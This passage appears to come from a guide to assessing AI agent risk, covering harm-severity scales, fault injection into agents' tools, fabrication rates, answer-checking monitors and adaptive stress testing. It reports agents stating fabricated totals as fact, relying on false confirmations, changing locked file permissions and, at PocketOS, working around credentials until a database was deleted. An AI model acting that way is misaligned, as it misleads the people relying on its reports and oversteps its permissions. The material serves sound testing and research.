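Aviation's classes mostly concern the aircraft and the people in or near it, but AI systems can also do harm by exposing private data or spreading false information. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues proposed a six-level scale. They adapted a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of whole chains of events.

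| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Reference examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash, a $20 million theft |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash, a $500 million scam |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
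| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since one death corresponds to $10 million at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5.

The death thresholds come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Level 1 ends at 21 deaths. Multiplying by the next number, 34, gives 714, and multiplying that by 55 gives 39,270. Multiplying by 89 and then by 144 gives about 3.5 million and 503 million. Wisakanto and colleagues justify the growing steps by arguing that harm from AI can cascade through society. But they also chose the starting point to produce practical thresholds, so the formula is a convenient way to set them, not evidence of how harm spreads.

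Besides deaths and money, the scale covers geopolitical effects, damage to the wider economy, long-term job losses, environmental damage and social disruption. A chemical spill that affects a local water supply counts as level 1, and martial law counts as level 3. The job figures appear to contain another misprint, because 15,000 people out of work for a year count as level 5, but level 3 requires 200,000. The scale also starts too high for many businesses. A failure that bankrupted a small company without hurting anyone might not reach level 1.

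Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a scale that starts much lower. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, using five levels of severity. These are the thresholds for three of the ten areas of harm:

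| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
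| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and democratic norms. On this scale, a refund agent that leaked one customer's address would do minor harm, one level above paying a small refund twice. The scale does not cover harm to animals or AI systems, and Saeri and colleagues caution against taking the low scores for AI welfare to mean that it is unimportant.

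A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5. In a pilot test, experts thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophe, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion but did not raise the top of level 4. They also concede that the same level may not be equally severe in every area. A permanent authoritarian takeover is at level 5, as are a million deaths, but the takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

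The two scales differ sharply in how much money they treat as equivalent to a death. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and a $100 billion loss at the same threshold, which works out at $100,000 per death. Wisakanto and colleagues use $10 million per death, a hundred times as much. A $100 billion loss is therefore in the top level of Saeri and colleagues' scale but no higher than level 4 of 6 on Wisakanto and colleagues'. The levels have similar names on both scales, so a report that a failure would be "severe" could mean very different things if it doesn't name the scale.

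### Equal scores and unequal dangers

A single score that combines severity and frequency can mislead if its severity weights are wrong. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use for AI agents multiplies the two and subtracts the result from 1. An AI model reviews each task for broken rules, and if an agent breaks several in one task, only the worst counts. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The scores are equal only because a high-severity violation has four times the weight of a low-severity one. If the first agent wipes a customer database and the second gets a refund wrong by a dollar, that ratio is much too small. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the first agent would do 250 times as much expected harm as the second.

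Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is the plain average of scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare, serious violations even further. If safety were a fourth equal part, a drop in its score from 1 to 0.99 would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. An agent could offset that by becoming slightly more consistent, even if the drop came from wiping a database once in every hundred tasks.

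Even with exact weights, two agents can have the same expected cost when only one of them risks a ruinous failure. Suppose one agent loses $10 once in 100 tasks and another loses $100,000 once in a million tasks. Both have an expected cost of ten cents a task. Over 10,000 tasks, the first will lose about $1,000 in roughly 100 small mistakes. The second has about a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and otherwise loses nothing. A shop with $20,000 in the bank can afford the first agent but might not survive a failure by the second. A company that runs a billion tasks could budget for either, since it would expect to lose about $100 million with each.

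Ranking failures by their worst case alone has the opposite flaw. An imaginative analyst can find a way for almost any agent with internet access to cause a disaster, and then every failure gets the top grade. It is more useful to compare routine failures by expected loss and set a separate limit at the largest loss that the owner, or anyone else affected, could bear.

Wisakanto and colleagues take a similar precaution by reporting the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that many mild scenarios cannot dilute a bad one. The levels run from 0 to 9 and combine severity with likelihood, so very different dangers can still get the same level. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths both score 6. The expected numbers of deaths are close, at seven and five, but only the second scenario could end a civilisation. Assessors therefore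 also publish a grid that shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood.

### What one number leaves out

Two failures with the same cost can differ in whether anyone can undo them. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between recoverable harms and permanent ones, such as the loss of secret information. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, as happened at PocketOS, but it cannot make a patient's diagnosis secret again after a stranger has read it. Including the price of repair in an expected cost helps little when the harm cannot be repaired.

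A small loss can become a large one if a failure goes unnoticed for long. An agent that overpays suppliers by $50 a day costs $50 if someone notices on the first day and $18,250 if nobody notices until the annual audit. Delay can also make a reversible failure permanent. A company that keeps its backups for 30 days no longer has a clean copy if it discovers corrupted records on day 40. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the predecessor of the current guidance, aircraft engineers had to assume that further failures, detected or not, could follow the first on the same flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable.

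A total also doesn't show who bears the losses. If a company saves $1 million a year by using an agent whose mistakes cost its customers $900,000, the total is a gain of $100,000, but the customers are worse off. In the Delphi study, experts judged users and the affected public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for preventing them to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, since the developers who could prevent a harm don't bear most of it. Under the FAA's current guidance, manufacturers should consider ground crew where relevant, as well as the people on board. An assessment of an AI agent should similarly list losses to customers and bystanders separately from losses to its owner.

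People also accept some risks more readily than others. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgment that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. They regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question that engineers cannot settle by calculation.

Thousands of businesses may also depend on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all at once. Suppose 10,000 shops use a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the failures are independent, about ten shops will have one in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never will. But if every failure comes from a flawed update that all the shops receive at once, they lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $500 million in the remaining year. The expected loss is the same, but an insurer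 that could easily cover the independent failures might go bankrupt when all the shops have one together.

Bloomfield and Rushby recall the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of computers in July 2024. They also warn that a minor risk can become intolerable when AI repeats it on a vast scale, even without a dramatic event. A severity grade for one copy of an agent misses both dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues count the lack of better methods for modelling such shared failures among the most important gaps in their own framework.

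### Numerical bands and false precision

Critics of numerical grades say the numbers make guesses look like measurements. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. They still recommend quantifying risks, but with generous safety margins and written assessments of harms that are hard to quantify.

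Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that different assessors may reach different results, especially for unprecedented events, and they use wide bands because exact figures would suggest false precision. They also require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions. They think a rough figure with written reasons is more useful to a decision-maker than a statement that some disaster is "plausible".

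This defence is convincing for severity when an agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. If a payment service refuses any transfer above $200 and stops after ten a day, the agent cannot lose more than $2,000 a day through that service, and a designer can work this out without forecasting. The defence is much weaker for harms such as the erosion of democratic norms, which have no natural unit. Someone has to decide how much damage to democratic norms gets the same score, say a 4, as a given amount of property damage.

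Wide bands also limit the effect of moderate mistakes. Each of the first five levels in the framework covers at least a twentyfold range of deaths, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can move a failure by at most one level. When an estimate falls near a boundary, the cautious choice is the higher grade, and teams using the framework likewise keep the highest well-justified estimate when members disagree. But if too much caution puts most failures in the top grade, the team can't use the grades to choose among them.

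Experts in the Delphi study distributed 100 percentage points across the five levels instead of choosing one, so someone could put 60 on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". For 18 of the 24 risks, they put an average of at least 10% on catastrophic harm within five years, assuming organisations and governments took no additional measures. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, and warn that small changes to the wording of the levels could push individual risks above or below the 10% line. That makes the results weak evidence that a risk at 11% is worse than one at 9%, though they are still good evidence that these experts are seriously worried.

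The FAA's current guidance exempts certain failures of evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from the usual probability analysis, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine how likely one is. The agency instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. Designers of an AI agent could treat the deletion of a live database the same way, by requiring a backup that the agent cannot access, regardless of how often they expect the agent to make that mistake.

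## Breaking the tools and data an AI agent depends on

The analysis of the online shop's refund agent found that an out-of-date order record could make it refund customers for goods they never returned. The analysis alone can't show whether the agent would notice the old date and ask for a fresh record, or send the money anyway. Testers can find out by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault to see how a system responds.

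### Fault injection before AI agents

Hardware engineers have long injected faults into circuits to learn how the circuits cope with radiation, which can flip stored bits between 0 and 1. They can put a circuit in a particle accelerator's beam or flip bits in a simulation. According to *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024), such tests help engineers predict how a circuit will behave when something goes wrong, find the components that most need protection, and check that the protection works. Engineers have to inject many faults because any one flipped bit may do no harm.

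Netflix applied the idea to software that customers were using. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by engineers at the company, describes a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines running Netflix's live services. It was meant to push engineers to write software that survives the loss of any one machine. Chaos engineering extends this to other disturbances, such as a surge of requests or a malformed setting. Programmers usually prepare for such trouble with timeouts (giving up on a slow component), retries and fallbacks. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), also from Netflix, notes that it is hard to know whether these measures will work when a component malfunctions.

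A video service's failure is usually obvious because the picture stops, but an agent that receives bad data may produce a fluent wrong answer. A test of an agent therefore needs a known right answer to compare with. Testers also have more reason to keep experiments on agents away from live systems, because an agent with a broken tool may do something nobody planned for.

### Running the test on an agent

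*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that automates most of the procedure. The software first runs the agent with working tools and records every response. It then runs the agent again on the same task, intercepts one chosen tool call, and returns an altered response. Other calls that the agent made in the first run get their recorded responses, and new calls go to the real tools.

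A customer might ask the shop for a refund on a kettle. In the clean run, the order record shows that the customer has not returned the kettle, so the agent refuses. In the second run, the software substitutes a record that wrongly shows that the kettle was returned. If the agent now gives the refund, the altered record is the likely cause.

Comparing one run with the fault to one without it can still mislead, because a model may act differently on identical inputs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, turning off the models' deliberate randomness where the settings allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it consistently. Testers therefore need several runs with the fault and several without it.

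Tests that break an agent's tools also need a rule for what happens when the agent retries a failed call. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave timeouts, network errors and locked databases a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while their other faults never cleared. For example, an agent that lacked permission to read a file could not fix this by retrying. It had to find the data elsewhere or report that it could not.

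The last step is to compare the agent's final answer with the truth. Kaynar and colleagues graded each answer as correct, a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact), or an honest failure (a report that the data is unavailable, or no result). This definition of fabrication is broader than the everyday one because it includes a wrong total that the agent calculated from real data. Two language models applied these coarse grades more consistently than finer categories of behaviour, such as "retry loop". They agreed on 94% of a sample of runs with the three grades, but on only 67% with the finer categories.

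### Four agents and nine faults

Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment with real files, real databases and a local web server. They wrote 30 tasks, each of which needs two to seven tool calls and has an alternative route to the right answer. They used nine fault types and ran each of four agents three times on every task under each fault type that suited the task, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

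| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same success rates, but half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. An employee can look up an order that an agent reports it could not find, but a false total may go straight into the accounts.

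All four agents are weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers used elsewhere in the study, so stronger agents may well do better. A weak agent may make some of these mistakes even when its tools are working.

The results varied even more between faults:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
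| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Network error | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Program exits with an error | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| File or record not found | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |

Agents that received partial data probably fabricated more often than the table's 38% for truncated data suggests. The fault was triggered in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing, often because the response had only one row and there was nothing to cut.

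Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault, more than the model, determines how an agent fails. Fault type does account for more of the variation in fabrication than the model does, but both shares are small, at about 6% and about 4%. The rest comes from the particular task, combinations of model and fault, and chance.

### Why half the data is worse than none

In one task the agent had to add up a company's revenue, which was $48,750. The fault removed half of the rows from the database's response without giving an error message. The agent added up the remaining rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". Its arithmetic was right and every number came from the database, so the only false part of the report was the phrase "all rows". If the database had refused access, the agent would have had an error message to report instead of numbers to add.

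Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts damaged data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. They also considered whether agents make things up because repeated retries confuse them. Among faults that never cleared, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried once or not at all. This is weaker evidence against the retry explanation than it looks, because truncated data never counts as a visible failure, so all runs with truncated data fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate.

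A more direct experiment kept the task and the intercepted call the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 20% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16% when they received a refusal. The difference was 25% against 0% for DeepSeek-V4 but only 37% against 33% for the smallest Llama model, which often fabricated even when its data was not truncated.

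Agents fabricated somewhat less when they reasoned in writing before acting. When the researchers removed this step, fabrication rose from 17% to 26% overall and from 38% to 52% on truncated data, though the share of correct answers stayed the same. Telling agents never to invent values was less useful. It cut fabrication after a permission error from 15% to 6%, but didn't help with truncated data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no cue to apply the instruction.

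When agents were refused access, they mostly failed honestly, partly because the test environment blocked an obvious workaround. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a file's permissions themselves, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these faults rose from 10% to 82%. The researchers count this as recovery, which is correct if the permission was a mistake, but an owner may have locked the file on purpose. The coding agent at PocketOS also worked around a credential problem, which led to a deleted database. Testers should therefore decide, for each refusal they inject, whether the agent should solve the problem or stop.

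### Adding a checker

Kaynar and colleagues tried to reduce fabrication with a monitor that combines a second, stronger model with code. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can advise the agent, for example, to stop repeating a call that will never work. It also checks the final answer. Code looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' responses and recalculates simple sums, averages and counts. A language model then checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. If the answer fails any check, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

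The division of labour matters because language models are poor at judging answers they cannot verify. In an early version, the monitor simply asked a model whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

The finished monitor raised correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut fabrication from 17% to 11%. It needed an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. The gains were uneven. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor but also gave fewer correct answers.

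On truncated data, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38% to 32%, and the version that checked final answers with code alone did not lower it. The monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs, because it starts only after an error. The false total of $32,000 passes every check because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. Changing the tool may work better. If the database sent the expected number of rows with every response, a few lines of code could detect the missing half.

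### Why another study found agents robust

Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults, but most of the 15 models they tested did nearly as well with faults as without. They concluded that models handle technical failures gracefully but remain sensitive to how a user words a request.

Better models are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The 15 models included some much newer than Kaynar and colleagues' four, but also GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024.

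The faults themselves were easier to notice, because about 90% of them produced an error. Of the faults the test software injected, 30% were timeouts, 25% were server errors, 20% were rate limits and 15% were network failures. Only 5% were truncated or incomplete data, and the rest were malformed or empty responses.

Few of these faults may have reached the agents at all. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software selects a fifth of tool calls for a fault. It then retries each of those calls itself, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, and passes the fault on only if every attempt fails. The share of calls on which the agent sees a fault is then

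0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about one in 48. Truncated data would reach it on about one call in 950. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent would have a 19% chance of meeting any fault and a 1% chance of receiving truncated data. Their written description has the agent doing the retrying, so the true exposure may have been higher. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, though, the high scores partly reflect how rarely anything broke.

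The scoring also hides the failures that worried Kaynar and colleagues. The fault robustness score is an agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks when their tools work and 76 when the tools fail. Both score 0.95, even if one admits that it could not finish the four tasks it lost to the faults and the other makes up four answers.

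In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) used older models and found that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. That count, too, includes only explicit errors. An agent designed to reflect on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The samples are too small to show that reflection made recovery less likely, but the results give no sign that it helped.

The two larger studies are therefore compatible, because agents may cope well with occasional errors that are clearly signalled and still accept errors that come with no warning. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the changes that agents encounter in practice.

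### Larger models and more retries

A company whose agent handles faults badly might try a larger model. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared two models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The agents reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this. The researchers ran 25 tasks on three agent frameworks (the software that manages an agent's steps), in 450 runs with faults and 900 without.

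Faults cut the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%. But about 93% of the faulted runs finished without crashing or running out of time, so a company that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because 91% of the faults were permanent and no agent can finish a task if the only suitable tool stays broken.

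The larger model kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller one, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37. Because the agents kept only about 0.4 of their score on average, the larger model could still have a large advantage or a large disadvantage. The evidence is therefore much less certain than the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", suggests. The study gives no reason to buy the larger model for its fault tolerance, but it doesn't prove that size is irrelevant.

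Some agents did well under faults by not using the tools. One converted units from memory, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo), an earlier and smaller study, found that every agent that answered correctly despite a frozen tool had never called it. Skipping the tool is harmless for a unit conversion, but a refund agent that did the same would be guessing whether the parcel had arrived.

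Mazumder and Lia tested another obvious remedy, retrying. They wrote or adapted 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault and ran them on five agents, which passed between 77 and 105 of them. Every agent did worst when a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without reporting an error. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three agents presented this figure as current, while the other two noticed the date and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

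The researchers gave the weakest agent, a Llama model, software that automatically repeated failed calls. The agent then passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three. On stale data it passed three, down from four. The software repeats a call only after an error, and an old census figure does not produce one. Repeating the call to an outdated source would have returned the same figure anyway. Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps instead.

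Retries worked for timeouts partly because of how the test is designed. AgentCheck alters only one particular call, so a repeated call gets the real response. The same retry software raised the pass rate for refused access from three in ten to ten in ten, which would rarely happen in practice because asking again does not usually grant permission. A team can't tell whether retries will help until it knows whether its real faults are temporary.

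The small ChaosLLM study suggests that the size of an error matters, as well as whether it is silent. According to its results table, agents gave a wrong answer in 7 of 45 runs when a tool returned obviously scrambled values, and in 24 of 45 when the values were only slightly wrong.

### What an injected fault can prove

Suppose an agent asks an airline's system to change a customer's flight. The testers block the change but let the system return "success", and the agent tells the customer that the new flight is booked. The agent has clearly passed on false information, but He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that testers often can't tell whether it also ignored evidence. The agent could have looked up the reservation and seen the old flight. To say that it ignored this evidence, testers must show that it saw the old flight before it spoke to the customer.

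He and colleagues used only cases in which the agent could have found the truth with its ordinary tools before relying on the false information. They ran the blocked-update test 141 times across five agents, and in 101 runs the agent relied on the false confirmation. It had already seen the contradicting record in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in the other 57. Only the 17 can be described as ignoring contrary evidence. In the other 84, the agent failed to check in time, which needs a different remedy.

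One such remedy is to prompt the agent to check. In a matched comparison of 115 pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. Without it, agents reread the reservation in 18 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false confirmation in all 115, up from 76.

In another test, the researchers altered a round-trip booking so that the return flight came before the outbound one. Both dates arrived in the same response, so the agent had the information it needed to spot the contradiction from the start, but it relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

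It takes a long time to work out what an agent had seen and when, and automatic methods did not do it reliably. The best method He and colleagues tried found the exact step at which an agent first relied on the false information in only about half of the applicable runs. A team that wants to make claims about agents ignoring evidence will have to read at least some of the records itself.

### Why safe repetition is not enough

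The unique refund numbers would make each refund idempotent, meaning that requesting it twice has the same effect as requesting it once, so the shop would not pay twice. But if the service pays and the connection drops before its reply arrives, the shop still won't know whether the customer got the money.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested what systems do when an action, such as updating a support ticket, is interrupted. The most complete system in the study records each action before sending it, uses a stable identifier to block repeats, and after a crash checks the receiving system to find out what happened, a step called reconciliation. In 200 tests with a crash or a repeated request, this system never carried out an action twice, while each of three simpler systems did so 117 times.

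Xu then switched off reconciliation and kept the protection against repeats. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where the crash came after the action had taken effect, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. This never occurred with reconciliation on. The result depends partly on the software reporting an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending the request again. If it resent the request with the same number, the reply might show whether the action had taken effect, provided that the other system reliably recognised the number.

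The fully protected system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu injected faults into the part that stores its records, the system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action as complete without a stored record. These results come from one author's software on 24 constructed cases. Xu also replayed saved model responses instead of running a model each time, so the study tests the software around an agent and not the agent's judgement.

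### How closely artificial faults resemble real ones

An injected fault is useful only if the agent would respond to a real one in much the same way. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which concerns faults in ordinary program code, lists the factors that affect how closely an injected fault resembles a real one: the kind of change, its location, the conditions that trigger it, the surrounding context, and the resulting failure. Ready-made fault catalogues make tests easy to control and repeat but may miss faults that arise only in a particular context.

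Kaynar and colleagues caused some real faults, such as locking a file so that the operating system itself returned a permission error. They simulated most of the others by returning the message that the real component would have sent. But they chose the nine fault types themselves and tested each one separately, so their overall fabrication rate of 17% doesn't predict how often any working agent would fabricate. An agent whose tools often cut off long responses would do worse than one that mostly runs into locked databases.

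Iannillo and colleagues instead based their mix of faults on public reports. They collected 57,240 discussions from the GitHub pages of MCP tools and used a language model to classify the failures they described. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 and agreed closely. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong content without an error, and 10% were delays or missing replies.

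Those shares describe the faults people report, which may differ from the faults that occur. The researchers acknowledge that users are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce, which helps explain why 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent. They cite a study of 520 software faults from space missions as support, but only 61% of those faults were of the kind that recurs reliably. Silent faults are probably underrepresented too, because people don't report wrong numbers they haven't noticed. The mix also leaves out truncated data, the fault that caused the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' tests.

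The shop's own FMEA and logs are better sources of failures to test than a public list. The FMEA already includes an out-of-date order record and a false timeout from the payment service, and the logs may contain real examples of both that testers can replay. A copy of a real response also keeps details that an invented one might lack, such as a line at the top of a truncated list that still gives the total number of orders.

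## Searching for situations in which the AI itself fails

An agent can make a bad choice even when its tools work and its data is correct. Suppose a customer asks the shop's refund agent for a refund two weeks after the deadline, and offers to take down a harsh review in return. The order record is correct and the payment service works. If the agent pays anyway, the failure comes from the model's decision. To find such failures before customers do, testers must search for the situations that cause them.

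### Why random tests miss rare failures

The simplest search is to give the agent ordinary cases and wait for a mistake. Suppose the refund agent makes a bad decision on one email in 10,000. A team that tries 10,000 randomly chosen emails has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and it needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Nearly all of this effort goes into emails the agent handles correctly.

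Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured this waste on a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. A typical trained version fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would need more than 300,000 attempts to be 95% sure of finding one fall, more than the humanoid's whole training took. With a shorter test, the developers would probably conclude that it never falls.

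### Adaptive stress testing

One alternative is to let a program control the simulated world and learn how to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a decision problem. At each step the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next move, and the system responds. Over many runs, the program learns which disturbances lead to failure.

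Reaching a failure is not enough, because bad enough luck can defeat almost any system. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. The program tries to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), on condition that the run ends in a failure

where s is the state of the simulation at each step, x is the disturbance, and p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in that state.

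The program learns from rewards that add up to this goal. It gets a large bonus if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is near zero for likely events and very negative for unlikely ones. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

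In a simple example, a car approaches a pedestrian over three steps. At each step, the sensor has a 10% chance of missing the pedestrian, and the pedestrian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaping in front of the car. A crash scores 100 points, and each metre of safe distance subtracts 10.

| Run | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Points at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor always works, car stops 2 m short | 0.73 | −0.3 | −20 | −20.3 |
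| Sensor misses twice, car stops 0.5 m short | 0.009 | −4.7 | −5 | −9.7 |
| Pedestrian leaps at the last step, car crashes | 0.00008 | −9.4 | 100 | 90.6 |
| Sensor misses three times, car crashes | 0.001 | −6.9 | 100 | 93.1 |

The second run receives a higher reward than the first, although neither ends in a crash, so the program learns to pursue sensor errors. It also favors whichever of the two crashes engineers can do more about.

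Lee and colleagues used the method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the FAA was still developing it. They searched for likely near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft and reported their findings to the developers. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, so they searched over the seeds of its random number generator. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter, so engineers can also reproduce any failure the search finds.

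A second version of the method runs an old and a new system side by side and rewards encounters in which only the new one fails. This is useful for any team replacing a model, because a new version can be better on average and still fail where the old one did not.

The method depends on the probabilities engineers supply. If they underestimate how often sensors fail, the crash it identifies as most likely may be the wrong one to fix first. It also gives the same bonus for a crash that scratches a bumper as for one that kills someone, unless engineers define failure more narrowly.

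A search for the single best path may also keep returning to one kind of failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, using a controller that balances a pendulum. To avoid it, they trained several search programs together, aiming to find different failures in proportion to how often each would occur.

### Learning from weaker versions

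Lee and colleagues could use the miss distance to tell a near-collision from a safe flight. Uesato and colleagues knew only whether each attempt had failed, which made the search harder. A robust agent fails so rarely that a program has almost no failures to learn from, so they used earlier versions of the agent, which had failed often during training.

They collected the training records, which listed each attempt's starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To test the final agent, they generated many sets of starting conditions, simulated only the set that the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. Rating a set takes very little computation compared with simulating it.

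For the humanoid, this search typically found a fall in 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing, and the median reduction across five agents was a factor of 3,100. On a simulated driving task, it found a crash in about five attempts instead of 1,000, with a median reduction of a factor of 198. Including the time needed to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

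Replaying the exact situations in which earlier versions failed takes less work. This often helped with the humanoid, but for one of the five agents it never found a failure. That agent had learned to handle those situations without becoming safe in similar ones.

The predictor works only if the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it will not find failures completely unlike the earlier ones. This is a serious limit for AI agents that gain abilities between versions. For example, if an early refund agent could not write code, the predictor has no data on what a later version might do with code.

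Corso and colleagues also extended this work. Their search programs can choose disturbances at every step of a run, whereas the predictor chooses only the starting conditions.

### From simulators to conversations

Neither method transfers directly to a language model, because nobody knows the probability of every email a customer might write, and there is no obvious equivalent of miss distance for a polite refusal. Testers now commonly use language models to invent situations and judge the results.

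Adapting the search still helps. *CART* (2026) compares an adaptive search, which uses earlier results to write new prompts, with replaying a fixed set of prompts. The adaptive search usually found a higher rate of failures, and more serious ones, though Claude models remained comparatively robust. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a similar idea for agents that use tools. Its software works out why an agent failed, groups failures with the same cause, and uses the explanations to write new tests that can run automatically.

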